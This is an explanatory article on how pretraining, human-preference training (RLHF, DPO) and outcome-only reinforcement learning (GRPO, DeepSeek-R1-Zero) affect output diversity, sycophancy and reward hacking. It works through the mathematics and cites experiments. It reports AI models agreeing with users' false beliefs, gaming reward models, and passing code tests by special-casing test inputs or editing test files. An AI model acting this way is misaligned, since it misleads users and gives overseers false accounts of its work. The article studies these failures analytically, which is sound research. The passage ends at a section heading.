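# Base models, human-feedback training and outcome-only reinforcement learning: effects on creativity, sycophancy and reward hacking

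## Three ways of training a chatbot and three behaviours to compare

A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. Most current chatbots run on a large language model, a neural network that developers first train to predict text (pretraining) and then train further to act as an assistant (post-training). A model that has only been pretrained is a base model. Post-training can reward answers that people like or answers that pass an automatic check. Researchers have asked whether these rewards differ in how they affect the variety and originality of a model's answers, its tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and its tendency to game its scoring method.

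### Base models

Language models process text as tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes pieces of words. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts a typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. In pretraining, the model is given a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training lowers the model's loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one in two and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens, most of them from web pages. To produce text, software picks one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

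That loss does not refer to a user, so a base model treats whatever it receives as the opening of a document. Web pages often list similar requests together, so a person who asked GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old might well get more phrases of the same kind instead of an explanation, as Fortune (2022) reported. In the RLHF Book, an online textbook, Nathan Lambert describes prompting Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and 2009 being a common year. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on the same base model, also named Bush, but stopped after two sentences giving his name and dates of office.

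That missing habit complicates every comparison with a base model. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) covers 120 base models and their post-trained counterparts, and measures the probability that each assigns to particular answer tokens. The base models put about 90% of their probability on those tokens when the prompt ended in a structured pattern, but below 10% when it ended without one. So a base model may show no flattery on a test because it was not answering the questions. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) handles this problem by averaging each base model's results over several prompts and both orders of the answer options.

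Another problem with using recent base models as baselines is that the web now contains a lot of chatbot output. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as relatively clean and compares it to uncontaminated steel from before the atomic tests. For newer base models such as Llama, nobody outside the developer can rule out training on other models' text.

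### Imitation and human feedback

The standard way of turning a base model into an assistant dates from InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT built from GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, called labelers, and had them write good answers to prompts. The team then continued GPT-3's training on these demonstrations, which covered about 13,000 prompts. This step is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The loss is still next-token prediction, but each instruction in the training text now comes with a suitable answer. SFT gives the model answers to imitate but doesn't show it which of two passable answers is better.

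Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) supplies that information, starting with comparisons between answers. Labelers ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that people are shown two outputs at a time because comparisons are easier to keep consistent than scoring individual answers.

Next comes the reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. For a prompt $x$ with preferred answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$, training lowers

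$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between the scores counts. A lead of one point amounts to a prediction that a labeler would prefer the first answer 73% of the time, which happens to be about how often InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another (72.6%). In a test with several groups of labelers, reward models predicted the choices of the people they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other labelers with 69.6%. Everything downstream optimizes against that imperfect guess.

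In the last step the team gave the SFT model a fresh set of 31,000 prompts with no human answers attached. The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable, while limiting how far a single update can go. The score carries a deduction:

$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

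Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, in this case the SFT model. An answer that has become ten times as probable as under the reference model loses $2.3\beta$ points. This is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. A smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimization. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to stop the model from over-optimizing an imperfect reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) write in *Direct Preference Optimization* that it also keeps answers varied and stops the model from collapsing onto single high-reward ones.

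Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of GPT-3 85% of the time, but what counted as better depended on their instructions. OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Findings about "RLHF" therefore always partly reflect the particular raters and the guidance they received.

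Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues proposed, reaches the same objective by a shorter road. For any reward function and any $\beta$, mathematics fixes which model would be the best possible one under the KL penalty. Rafailov and colleagues turned that relation round, so that a model's own probabilities define the reward it would be optimal for: $\beta\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. In a comparison of two answers to one prompt, the extra term cancels. What remains is the logarithmic part, $s(y)$ for short, and it takes the place of the reward model's score in the earlier loss:

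$$-\log\sigma\big(s(y_w)-s(y_l)\big).$$

Training on this loss makes preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones, without a separate reward model or sampling new answers during training. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), DPO matched or outperformed PPO at controlling sentiment, summarizing and dialogue. It has since become a standard alternative for models with downloadable weights, according to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026). RLHF and DPO together make up preference training.

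### Rewards from automatic checks

Outcome-only reinforcement learning, which researchers usually call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), replaces the reward model with a verifier, a program that checks only the final result. For example, it compares a final number with an answer key or runs code against a suite of tests. A correct number earns the full reward even if the reasoning that led to it is bad.

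The most familiar algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). PPO trains an extra network to estimate how well an answer ought to do. GRPO instead samples a group of answers to the same question and uses their average reward as the yardstick. The advantage of answer $i$, the weight with which training pushes it up or down, is

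$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Suppose the model answers a sum four times and gets it right once. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The correct answer receives an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes every token of the correct answer more likely and every token of the wrong answers less likely. If three of the four were right, each correct answer would receive only +0.58, so a correct answer is reinforced more strongly when it is rare. If all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *Navigate the Unknown* (2025) identifies this as a weakness on hard questions, where most attempts earn zero.

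GRPO can also be used with a learned reward model, as it was in *DeepSeekMath*, where it followed SFT, so using GRPO does not in itself make training outcome-only. The historical example of training a base model directly with outcome rewards is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, described in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters, and skipped SFT. It used a short template to instruct the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. Each of the 10,400 training steps used 32 questions, with 16 sampled answers per question. The reward gave equal weight to a correct result and to following the format. The model's average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions grew much longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake"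 became several times as frequent.

DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for these reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them in large-scale training. It also kept the KL penalty very light, at 0.001, and replaced the reference model every 400 steps with the latest version of the model being trained, so the penalty slowed the model's drift from the base without holding it near any fixed reference. Other projects drop the penalty altogether, as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) does.

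R1-Zero was a poor chatbot because its text was hard to read and it mixed English and Chinese within a single line of reasoning. This kind of training, which later work calls RL-Zero, comes closest to isolating the effect of outcome rewards, but it does not isolate it fully. DeepSeek acknowledged that the web pages in its pretraining data included many answers from OpenAI's models and a large amount of mathematical reasoning. The template also presented each question as a conversation between a user and an assistant. Some behaviour that seems to come from outcome rewards may therefore have already been in the base model, learned from other models' answers.

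### Mixed recipes

Most models called "RL-trained" also had SFT and preference training before or between rounds of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1, the model that DeepSeek released for general use, combined these methods in several stages. The developers fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand worked solutions in a conversational first-person style, then ran outcome-based reinforcement learning with an added reward for staying in one language. They used the resulting model to generate solutions, kept the correct ones, and fine-tuned the base model again on about 800,000 examples, about 200,000 of them unrelated to reasoning. A second round of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps, with preference rewards added for the last 400.

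On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model picks the better of two open-ended answers, R1-Zero won 24.7% of comparisons, the model that came out of the second fine-tuning won 62.1%, and the finished R1 won 87.6%. On AIME, the same three models scored 77.9%, 78.1% and 79.8%. Crediting outcome rewards with the whole difference between R1 and its base model would therefore be about right for mathematics but badly wrong for how the model talks to people. This error is easier to avoid with model families such as Olmo 3, whose developer published a checkpoint after each stage.

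The training stages overlap. OpenAI picked InstructGPT's SFT checkpoint by its reward model score, so the "imitation only" baseline already slightly favoured what labelers liked. The InstructGPT models in the main results also kept training on some of the original pretraining text during reinforcement learning.

A second confound is the identity of the grader. To train its reward model for helpfulness, DeepSeek collected 66,000 pairs of answers and had DeepSeek-V3, its earlier chatbot, judge each pair four times with the order shuffled, so the preferences used in R1's preference training were largely a chatbot's. In Constitutional AI, a method from the developer Anthropic, the model criticizes and revises its own outputs against a list of written principles. Language models are also used to verify answers. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026)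 found rule-based checkers fragile when the answer is a matrix or a piecewise function, because one correct answer can be written in many ways. In 168 cases where a popular rule-based checker and OpenAI's o3 model disagreed, human judgement agreed with o3 94% of the time. A language model that checks answers against a key is probably the better verifier for such problems, but using one brings back the learned grader that outcome-only training had removed.

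### Variety, flattery and gaming the score

Diversity is the degree to which a model's answers to the same prompt differ from one another. For example, a sample prompt in InstructGPT's documentation is for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach, befriends a seal and returns home. If the bears in a hundred samples have different names and troubles, diversity is high. If most of the stories open with the same sentence and end on the same lesson, the model shows mode collapse, meaning its answers concentrate on one or a few types. Researchers usually draw many samples per prompt and count distinct answers or distinct word sequences. To measure differences in meaning, they convert each text into a vector, with similar texts close together, and average the distances between vectors. The result depends on temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities when it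 generates text, so a fair comparison keeps the temperature fixed.

A creative answer must be both new and good, so diversity alone is not enough. A hundred strings of random words would get top marks on most diversity measures without containing a story. A bear story with an effective turn that few writers would have thought of is creative even if the model produces it only once. Measuring creativity therefore requires both a judgement of quality, from human raters or a language model, and a test of novelty, such as a comparison with existing texts or with other writers' answers to the same prompt. Using a language model as the judge is risky because it may share the tastes that preference training instilled. DeepSeek instructed its judge to consider correctness, helpfulness, relevance and concision, and then creativity and novelty "when needed". In mathematics and programming, where a verifier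 determines quality, researchers often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct.

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. For example, a model may correctly say that the Great Wall of China is not visible from the Moon when a user asks neutrally, but agree that it is visible when another user first says "I'm fairly sure you can see it". The usual test is to ask the same question with and without the user's opinion and count how often the answer moves towards that opinion. In variants, the user pushes back on a correct answer, or submits the same piece of writing once as their own and once as a stranger's. Because a model should change its answer when the user offers a good reason, careful tests have the user assert something false or give no reason at all.

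Reward hacking is earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. When DeepSeek trained R1, the model's performance on competitive programming problems fell as its score from the helpfulness reward model rose, so DeepSeek used preference rewards only for the last 400 steps. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the typical curve, in which the true objective improves along with the proxy for a while and then gets worse. Measuring reward hacking therefore requires a second measure that is not used in training. When the reward comes from a test suite, researchers run further tests that the model never trained against, and read the code for tricks such as recognizing the test inputs and printing the expected outputs.

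The same behaviour can be both sycophancy and reward hacking. If raters give higher scores to answers that agree with the user, a model can learn to score well by agreeing, which nobody intended. But a base model may also side with the user without any reward, because people in its training text tend to agree with each other. Evidence of sycophancy in a chatbot therefore does not identify its cause unless the base model has been given the same test.

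## What the mathematics of each training objective predicts

Each training method described so far has an objective, a number that training pushes up or down. Some algebra shows which model would score best on each objective if optimization were perfect. The answers differ between the three regimes and lead to predictions about variety, flattery and cheating that experiments can check.

### Imitation copies the mixture in the text

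Take a story prompt with four possible endings, and suppose that authors in the pretraining text use them 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time. Write $p$ for those frequencies and $q$ for the model's probabilities. The average loss is

$$-\sum_y p(y)\log q(y)=H(p)+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

The entropy $H(p)$ measures how evenly the authors' choices are spread over the endings, and the model cannot change it. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $q$ equals $p$. The lowest possible loss is therefore 1.28, which a model reaches only by giving the endings exactly 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. A model that put 83% on the most common ending and divided the rest in the original proportions would have a loss of 1.75.

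The same argument applies to opinions and cheating. If 30% of the replies to a false belief in the training data agree with it, the ideal base model agrees 30% of the time. The model has no reward to exploit, but it should write code that special-cases the tests about as often as the programmers in its training data did.

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, but on different text. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, describe it as minimizing a divergence from the distribution of the training set. If a few dozen labelers all write in one house style, the model that best minimizes the loss will write in that style too, so the narrowing comes from the demonstrations and not from the loss. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) supports this reading. In its experiments, fine-tuning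 could raise or lower diversity towards the target level, and whether a model ended up too uniform or too varied depended on the model and the dataset.

### The optimum of reward minus a KL penalty

RLHF maximizes the reward after the KL penalty. Averaged over a model's answers to a single prompt, that is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

To find the best $\pi$, start from a candidate:

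$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives $r(y)=\beta\log\big(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)+\beta\log Z$, the relation that Rafailov and colleagues turned round to obtain DPO. Putting this expression for $r$ back into the objective leaves

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

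The first term is the same for every model. The second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. It gives each answer a probability proportional to the reference model's probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, a reweighting that statisticians call an exponential tilt. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior, the exponentiated reward as the evidence, and the optimum as the posterior.

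Suppose the reference model gives four endings probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Readers rate the first ending 1.0 and the others 0.5, and $\beta$ is 0.25. The first ending's weight is $0.4\times e^4$, or 21.8, and the other three weights are 2.2, 1.5 and 0.7. Dividing by their sum gives the first ending a probability of 0.83. The exponential of the entropy measures the effective number of endings. It equals four when all four are equally likely and one when only one remains, and here it falls from 3.6 to 1.9.

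| Setting | Ending 1 | Ending 2 | Ending 3 | Ending 4 | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 3.6 |
| Ratings, β = 1 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 3.2 |
| Ratings, β = 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 1.9 |
| Ratings, β = 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 1.1 |
| Pass/fail, endings 1 and 4 pass, β = 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 1.8 |

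Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the model that maximizes reward writes the top-rated ending every time. Korbak and colleagues stress that better rewards or more exploration would not help. Even if the ratings captured human taste perfectly, maximizing reward alone would still put all the probability on the top-rated text.

However, the tilt does not inherently favour conventional answers. If raters instead give the rare fourth ending 1.0 and the rest 0.5, the fourth ending rises from 10% to 45% at the same $\beta$ and becomes the most likely, while the effective number of endings stays at about 3.6. Preference training could therefore make a model more original if raters rewarded good, unusual answers. But it can only multiply the reference model's existing probabilities, so an ending that model would never write remains at zero.

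### When small differences in reward leave one answer

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, asked whether the objective has a diverse solution in the first place. They compared two answers, $a$ and $b$, at the optimum, where $Z$ cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}\times\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}.$$

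The ratio between two answers' probabilities therefore grows exponentially with the difference in their rewards. If the reference model considers two answers equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at $\beta=0.001$, a common setting, the better one ends up $e^{100}$ times as probable, a factor of more than $10^{43}$. No reward model is accurate enough to justify so strong a preference, but a perfect optimizer would still produce it. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that loss of diversity is often the correct solution to the problem developers set, and that a better algorithm would only reach it more reliably.

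DeepSeek used the same $\beta$ for R1-Zero. If each round of training had reached its optimum before DeepSeek replaced the reference model, $n$ rounds would have had the same effect as one round with $\beta/n$.

The ratio formula also implies that a better but less likely answer overtakes a worse but likelier one once the reward gap exceeds $\beta$ times the gap in log probability under the reference model. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, two good answers had rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, and the better one was about seven times less likely under the reference model. The formula predicted a switch at $\beta=0.132$, and the trained models switched between 0.15 and 0.10. In a setting this simple, training closely follows the theoretical optimum.

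The objective amplifies errors in the reward exponentially, just as it amplifies real quality. If the reference model produces an answer once in a thousand tries and the reward model overrates it by two points, say because it is long and confident, then at $\beta=0.25$ its odds rise by a factor of $e^8$, about 3,000, and the trained model gives it 75% of the time. For preference training, this predicts a form of reward hacking in which the answers with the most inflated scores take over as the penalty weakens, even if they were very rare before.

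### A pass/fail verifier only filters

If the reward comes from a program that checks whether the bear in the story gets home, instead of from ratings, and only the first and fourth endings pass, those two earn 1 and the other two earn 0. Training multiplies the probabilities of both passing endings by the same factor, so their ratio stays 4:1. As $\beta$ shrinks, their probabilities approach 0.8 and 0.2, and the effective number of endings approaches 1.6, whereas under the ratings it would approach 1.

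Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls this limit the filtered model, which is the reference model with its failing answers removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up. It has the smallest KL divergence from the reference of any model that always passes. Sampling the base model repeatedly and discarding every failure could produce the same result.

Outcome-only training should leave the variety among a model's correct answers unchanged. It should not let the model solve a problem that the base model could never solve. Since the tilt raises the chance of passing on every prompt, pass@k should not fall below the base model's for any $k$. If a trained model does worse than its base when both get many attempts at the questions it trained on, the cause must be something other than the ideal objective.

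GX-Chen and colleagues nevertheless count equal rewards among the causes of collapse, because they call a solution diverse only if all high-reward answers have high probability. When correct answers receive equal rewards, training preserves the ratios between their probabilities in the base model, so an answer that was rare relative to the others stays that way. Lowering $\beta$ does not help, because these ratios do not depend on it. By their definition, a base model that gives one correct answer far more often than the others has already collapsed. Their result therefore does not establish that training with a verifier makes correct answers more alike than they were in the base model.

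In practice, training can make a model stop giving one of two equally rewarded answers. GX-Chen and colleagues rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model equally for printing "1" or "2". The ideal solution keeps the two numbers in their original proportions. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model instead ended up printing a single number, usually "1", which the base model had favoured.

Their remedy is a change to the reward. Among the answers that score above a threshold, the method picks the one that the reference model finds likeliest and uses it as an anchor, $z$. Every other good answer then receives

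$$\bar r(y)=r(z)+\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

In the bear example, the fourth ending would earn about 1.35 instead of 1, just enough to make it as probable as the first. With this change, the model printed "1" and "2" about equally often in many runs of the number task. On open-ended questions with a learned reward model, the better of the two versions produced 4.62 distinct kinds of answer on average, against 3.96 for GRPO and 4.01 before training. Its score from a second reward model, not used in training, also rose. However, the average distance in meaning between answers was the same as with GRPO and lower than before training, so the method recovered only some kinds of variety.

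A similar filter applies to reward hacking. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) considers a verifier that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Both kinds earn the same reward, so at the optimum the wrong ones make up the same share of accepted answers as they did in the base model. Suppose a base model solves a programming task properly 20% of the time, passes by exploiting a gap in the tests 5% of the time and fails otherwise. After ideal training, it would solve the task properly 80% of the time and cheat 20% of the time. A user would see four times as much cheating, although cheats made up one in five passing answers both before and after training.

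Anyone who claims that outcome rewards "amplify" cheating therefore needs to state which set of answers the share of cheating is calculated over. Li and colleagues add that the invariance holds for each prompt separately. When answers to many prompts are pooled, the share can change even under a pure filter, because training raises the pass rate more on some prompts than on others.

### Raters' taste for familiar text

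The filter result creates a puzzle about preference training. Thousands of jokes about coffee are equally good, and raters with no preference among them would leave their relative probabilities alone. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters do have a preference, for text that feels familiar. They cite psychological findings that people like what they have met before and take easily processed statements to be truer and better. The team models the learned reward as

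$$r(y)=r_{\text{true}}(y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y),$$

plus a noise term that depends only on the prompt. The base model's log probability stands in for familiarity, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the taste for it. In the exponential tilt, the second term turns into a power of the reference probability:

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\gamma}\,e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta},\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

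Any positive $\alpha$ makes $\gamma$ larger than one, and raising probabilities to such a power favours answers that were already likely. Suppose the four story endings are equally good. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, $\gamma$ is 2 and the probabilities become 0.53, 0.30, 0.13 and 0.03. If $\alpha$ is three times $\beta$, $\gamma$ is 4, the first ending's probability rises to 0.72 and the fourth's falls almost to zero. The effect resembles sampling whole answers at a temperature of $1/\gamma$. A pass/fail verifier has no $\alpha$ term, so the clearest predicted difference between the two kinds of reward is that preference training should narrow the choice among equally good answers, while outcome-only training should not.

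To measure the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers with the same prompt and the same correctness rating, the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both with an uncertainty of 0.07.

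This is good evidence that $\alpha$ is positive, but it does not give the size of $\gamma$. The estimate uses the average log probability per token and HelpSteer's rating scale, while the formula needs the log probability of the whole answer and the reward model's scale. Equally correct answers can also differ in quality. If likelier text is clearer, part of the measured bias is a sensible preference for clarity. More data would not remove the bias, whatever its source. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* notes that even a perfectly estimated preference reward can keep the bias, because the raters themselves have it.

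*Verbalized Sampling* proposes a remedy that requires no training. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of a single joke. Zhang and colleagues reason that a collapsed model still gives its most typical response, but when the request is for a distribution, that response is a spread of answers like the one learned in pretraining. In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as asking directly. When people rated pairs of jokes from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), the average rose from 1.83 to 3.01.

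A plain request for five jokes scored 2.93, so the probabilities may add little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) gives another reason to doubt their value. On simple questions with many valid answers, it compared the original prompt with a request to list all the answers. Within the first 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 78% of the valid ones with the original prompt and 93% with the request to list them all. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model covered 89% and 92%, respectively. Both techniques depend on the model having its earlier answers in context as it writes the next one, which may explain much of the gain.

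Zhang and colleagues' own test on Tülu 3 found a loss of diversity that their theory doesn't explain. They asked the 70-billion-parameter version for poems at several stages of training and measured how much the poems differed in meaning. The base model's diversity score was 45.4%. With direct prompting, the score was 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. Biased raters could explain the second drop, but the first, larger drop came before any preference training. With the new prompt, the model after DPO kept about two-thirds of the base model's diversity, so it could still produce much of the variety missing under direct prompting.

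### When approval turns into agreement

The same tilt can raise sycophancy, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the conditions under which it does. Their $\beta$ is the inverse of the usual one, so a large value means strong optimization. In the formulas below, $\beta$ is the usual weight on the KL penalty.

Let $g(y)$ be 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. The average of $g$ is then the rate of agreement. Their first theorem gives the change in that rate:

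$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g]=\frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\big(g,\,e^{r/\beta}\big).$$

To prove this, note that the new average of $g$ is the old average of $g\,e^{r/\beta}$ divided by $Z$, and $Z$ is the old average of $e^{r/\beta}$. Subtracting the old average of $g$ therefore leaves the covariance of $g$ and $e^{r/\beta}$ under the old distribution, divided by $Z$. Agreement rises exactly when this covariance is positive, meaning that agreeing answers are overrepresented among those with large weights $e^{r/\beta}$.

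Suppose a base model has learned by imitation to agree with a false belief 30% of the time. Agreement earns a reward of 1.0, correction earns 0.5, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The weights are $0.3\times e^2=2.22$ for agreement and $0.7\times e^1=1.90$ for correction, so the agreement rate rises to 54%. The half-point higher reward for agreement is enough to produce this increase, even if nobody rewards falsehood as such.

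Shapira and colleagues point out that the change is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the base model's rate of agreement, and conclude that training has almost nothing to amplify in a model confident in its own knowledge. This holds only when optimization is weak. With the same half-point gap, a model that agrees 1% of the time rises to 2.7% at $\beta=0.5$ and to 60% at $\beta=0.1$.

When optimization is weak, the direction of the change depends only on the average rewards, so agreement grows if agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections. Strong optimization can reverse the direction because the exponential gives great weight to a few very high scores. Suppose every correction scores 0.6, while 90% of agreeing answers score 0.4 and the other 10%, which are especially charming, score 1.0. Corrections have the higher average. Starting from 30%, agreement falls to 28% at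 $\beta=1$ but rises to 71% at $\beta=0.1$, an increase that a check of average scores would miss.

The reward gap comes from people's comparisons. Shapira and colleagues consider pairs of one agreeing and one correcting answer, and take the average log-odds that raters choose the agreeing one. For a reward model that fits the raters' choices perfectly, the average reward gap is positive exactly when the average log-odds are positive. This average can be negative even when raters choose agreement more often overall, because a few strong preferences for correction can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement. For example, if raters choose agreement 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten and correction 99% of the time in the tenth, they choose agreement in 54% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds are slightly negative (−0.09).

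Raters may favour agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that, if the second reason matters, a reward learned from users' ratings of their own conversations would be more sycophantic than one learned from independent labelers' ratings. In their computational experiments, public reward models favoured agreement on roughly 30–40% of the test prompts.

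They also derive a correction, which subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. Let $m_1$ be the base model's average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over agreeing answers and $m_0$ the average over corrections. The penalty that just prevents an increase is

$$\lambda^*=\max\!\left\{0,\ \beta\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}.$$

In the example where agreement rises to 54%, $\lambda^*$ is 0.5, which cancels the reward gap and returns agreement to 30%. Among models no more sycophantic than the base, the penalized model is the closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF optimum, so other learned preferences change as little as possible. The penalty does not reduce the 30% inherited from the base model. It also requires a detector that can tell during training that the user is wrong and that the answer endorses the error. Polite evasion is hard to distinguish from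 soft endorsement, and a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

With a correct answer key, the covariance has the opposite sign. Agreeing with a false belief receives a reward of 0 and correcting it receives 1, so at $\beta=0.5$ the rate of agreement falls from 30% to about 5%. Outcome-only training should therefore reduce sycophancy on the questions it checks. The formula treats each prompt separately and gives no prediction for conversations that no verifier can check, such as one about someone's business plan.

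### Where real training departs from the ideal

Many outcome-only projects have dropped the KL penalty. Dymetman and *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) both prove that the objective then gives the same score to every model that always passes. A model that repeats a single correct answer scores the same as one that uses every correct answer, so which of them training produces depends on the path it takes.

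Lochab and colleagues show that sampling favours correct answers that are already common. In a group of 16 attempts, a correct answer with probability 0.4 appears 6.4 times on average, and one with probability 0.1 appears 1.6 times. GRPO gives each passing attempt the same advantage, so the common answer receives four times as much total reinforcement and appears even more often in the next group. Once the rarer answer's probability has fallen to 1%, 85% of groups contain no example of it. In simulations that started with all the correct answers equally likely, chance imbalances in the samples still grew until one arbitrary answer dominated.

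*F-GRPO* (2026) examines the same weakness by looking at the correct answers that a group of samples misses. A group that contains both passes and failures updates the model even if it includes no rare correct answer, and the update can lower the probability of correct answers that weren't sampled. RLHF with PPO also learns from the model's own samples, so it can lose rare good answers in the same way.

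*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards collapse to the expected-return objective itself, which KL regularization only counteracts, and proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome. Although Lochab and colleagues treat the objective as neutral between end points, the two accounts may be compatible. The end points are all equally good under the objective, but the steepest path towards them runs through the answers that are already likely.

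A small penalty may not be enough to preserve variety either, because a network with limited parameters may be unable to represent the filtered model. Dymetman illustrates this with five possible outputs, three of them valid. One candidate model passes 93% of the time and spreads probability over the valid outputs almost as the filtered model does. Another passes 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output. By his formulas, the second scores better once $\beta$ drops below about 0.06. When the network can't represent the filtered model, a weak penalty can therefore favor a slightly more accurate model with much less variety.

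The tilt formula also assumes that training can adjust each prompt's answers independently, but in a real model all prompts share the same weights. Li and colleagues show that every prompt on which the verifier accepts a wrong answer pushes that answer's probability up, and every prompt on which the verifier rejects it pushes the probability down. A cheat that works on nearly every task, such as editing the test file, can therefore grow beyond its inherited share, while one that works on a single task may shrink. Training runs on a very small model departed from the filter in both directions.

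The reward model is an additional source of error in preference training. Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited comparison data and exact optimization in their theorems, and they acknowledge that an imperfect reward model could alter the predicted changes. The predicted directions of change are therefore more trustworthy than the predicted sizes. Percentages such as the 54% above illustrate the mechanism but are not forecasts for any actual chatbot.

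### One kind of misbehaviour for each loss function

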